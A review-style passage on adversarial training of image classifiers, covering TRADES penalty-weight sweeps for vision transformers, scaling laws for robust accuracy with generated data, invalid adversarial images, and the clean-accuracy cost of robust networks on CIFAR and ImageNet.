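The wide residual networks in these comparisons are convolutional, meaning each unit responds to a small patch of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which of them to combine. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with TRADES and the 50 million images of Wang, Pang and colleagues. Their largest network reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. These robust accuracies exceed those of the RobustBench leaders, but the networks are not in the April 2026 rankings, so the figures rest on the paper's own tests.

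Wu, Song and colleagues also varied the penalty weight on CIFAR-10 with a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2.

| $\beta$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

In the transformer, raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowers both clean and robust accuracy, so the usual $\beta = 6$ would be a poor choice. In the AutoAttack sweep with ResNet-18 and no generated images, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points but raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points.

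The reason could be the architecture, the extra data or both. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that $\beta = 5$ worked best for wide residual networks with generated images, so the architecture is the more likely explanation. Either way, a comparison that keeps the $\beta$ chosen for an older network can put TRADES at a disadvantage.

Other settings mattered much more than $\beta$. Replacing stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for updating the weights, with the newer Lion algorithm raised ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 75.06% to 94.35%. The same change barely affected WRN-28-10, whose AutoAttack accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.42%. Tripling the number of epochs raised ViT-B/2's robust accuracy by 1.2 points. A larger transformer gained 0.9 points in the original training time and 3.7 points when trained five times as long.

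The transformer depended heavily on generated images. In shorter runs tested with PGD-40, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85% robust and 77.16% clean accuracy when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% and 94.40% when trained on nine generated images for every real one. Training on generated images alone gave nearly the same result, 73.56% and 94.41%.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

To find out how far this kind of progress can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with quality ranging from an FID of 35.54 to 1.65. Nearly every image appeared only once during training, so the results measure the value of new images.

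They then fitted a formula for the test loss. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training images, its main form for a given image quality is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited images. Better images lower both $E$ and $B$. The formula also predicted the loss for two generators that were not used to fit it.

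The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation $C$ between network size $N$ and amount of data $D$. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so $C \approx kND$ for some constant $k$.

1. Substitute $D = C/(kN)$, so that the loss depends only on $N$.
2. Set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. This gives $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$. At the optimum, a 1% larger network and 1% more images would lower the loss by the same amount.
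3. Solve for the two quantities:

$$N^* \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for $N^*$ and 0.52 for $D^*$. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times larger and the training set 3.3 times larger. Extra images help less when their quality is poor. For the worst generator, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the additional computation should go into a larger network.

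By this formula, the best earlier network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same training computation to train a smaller network, WRN-82-8, on many more images. WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the earlier network, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. This gain of 0.9 points is about twice what the improved KL loss gained on CIFAR-10, and the smaller network takes less than a third of the computation to run.

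The study doesn't show how the loss affects scaling, because every run used TRADES with $\beta = 5$. If a better loss lowered $A$ or $B$ in the formula, its advantage would shrink as networks and data sets grew. If it lowered $E$, the advantage would persist. If it raised an exponent, the network would need less data or fewer parameters to approach the limit. Measuring this would require repeating the grid of runs with at least one other loss and comparing the results by accuracy, since $L$ is itself the TRADES loss.

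The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, about 3,000 years on 25,000 current accelerators. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the runs it is based on, the largest of which took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

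They looked for a cause of this ceiling in the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions. They judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning the images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people would correctly classify every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

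Three participants from the research team are too few to estimate human accuracy precisely. But the invalid images show that attacks within the 8/255 budget sometimes change what a picture depicts, so no network could reach 100% robust accuracy without learning wrong answers, whichever loss it was trained with. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. If they do, a loss that gives extra weight to the images with the worst outputs under attack would also give it to some wrong labels.

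### Larger networks on ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, much of the progress has come with larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites strong results from Swin-L, a large transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a Swin-L with MeanSparse as the top RobustBench network by AutoAttack accuracy, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure may be too high, because adapted attacks lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of MeanSparse networks by two to three points on the CIFAR data sets. These networks also differ in architecture and training, so their ranking does not show which loss works best.

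### The cost in clean accuracy

Most papers compare a robust network's clean accuracy with that of other robust networks. Bunzel instead compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column includes only networks for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The number of these networks is in brackets.

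| Data set and budget | Best ordinary network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

Comparing networks of equal architecture is most relevant to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often use newer designs or more data. The middle column also appears to contain an error for CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points behind its reference, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the figure *VanillaBench* gives for a similar network on CIFAR-10. The 14.0-point average in the last column doesn't use such substitute references, but it covers only ten networks.

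These averages also mix strong and failed defences. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the smallest gap between networks with the same architecture is 2.18 points, which matches a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy. The largest gap to the best ordinary network is 54.8 points, which matches a network built for provable robustness.

Recent robust networks lose much less clean accuracy. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10, 3.6 points more than the TRADES network trained with 20 million generated images and 2.3 points more than the DyART network. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches 80.75%, 8.2 points more than the TRADES network trained with 50 million images. The improved KL loss reduces that gap to 6.9 points, the smallest in Bunzel's comparison. Robust training probably lowers accuracy by more than these gaps, because the robust networks learned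 from millions of generated images that the ordinary ones did not have.

Combining networks can recover more clean accuracy than any of these changes to the loss. MixedNUTS, third on the CIFAR-100 ranking, mixes the outputs of a robust WRN-70-16 and an ordinary classifier. It has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading TRADES network, but every prediction requires two large networks.
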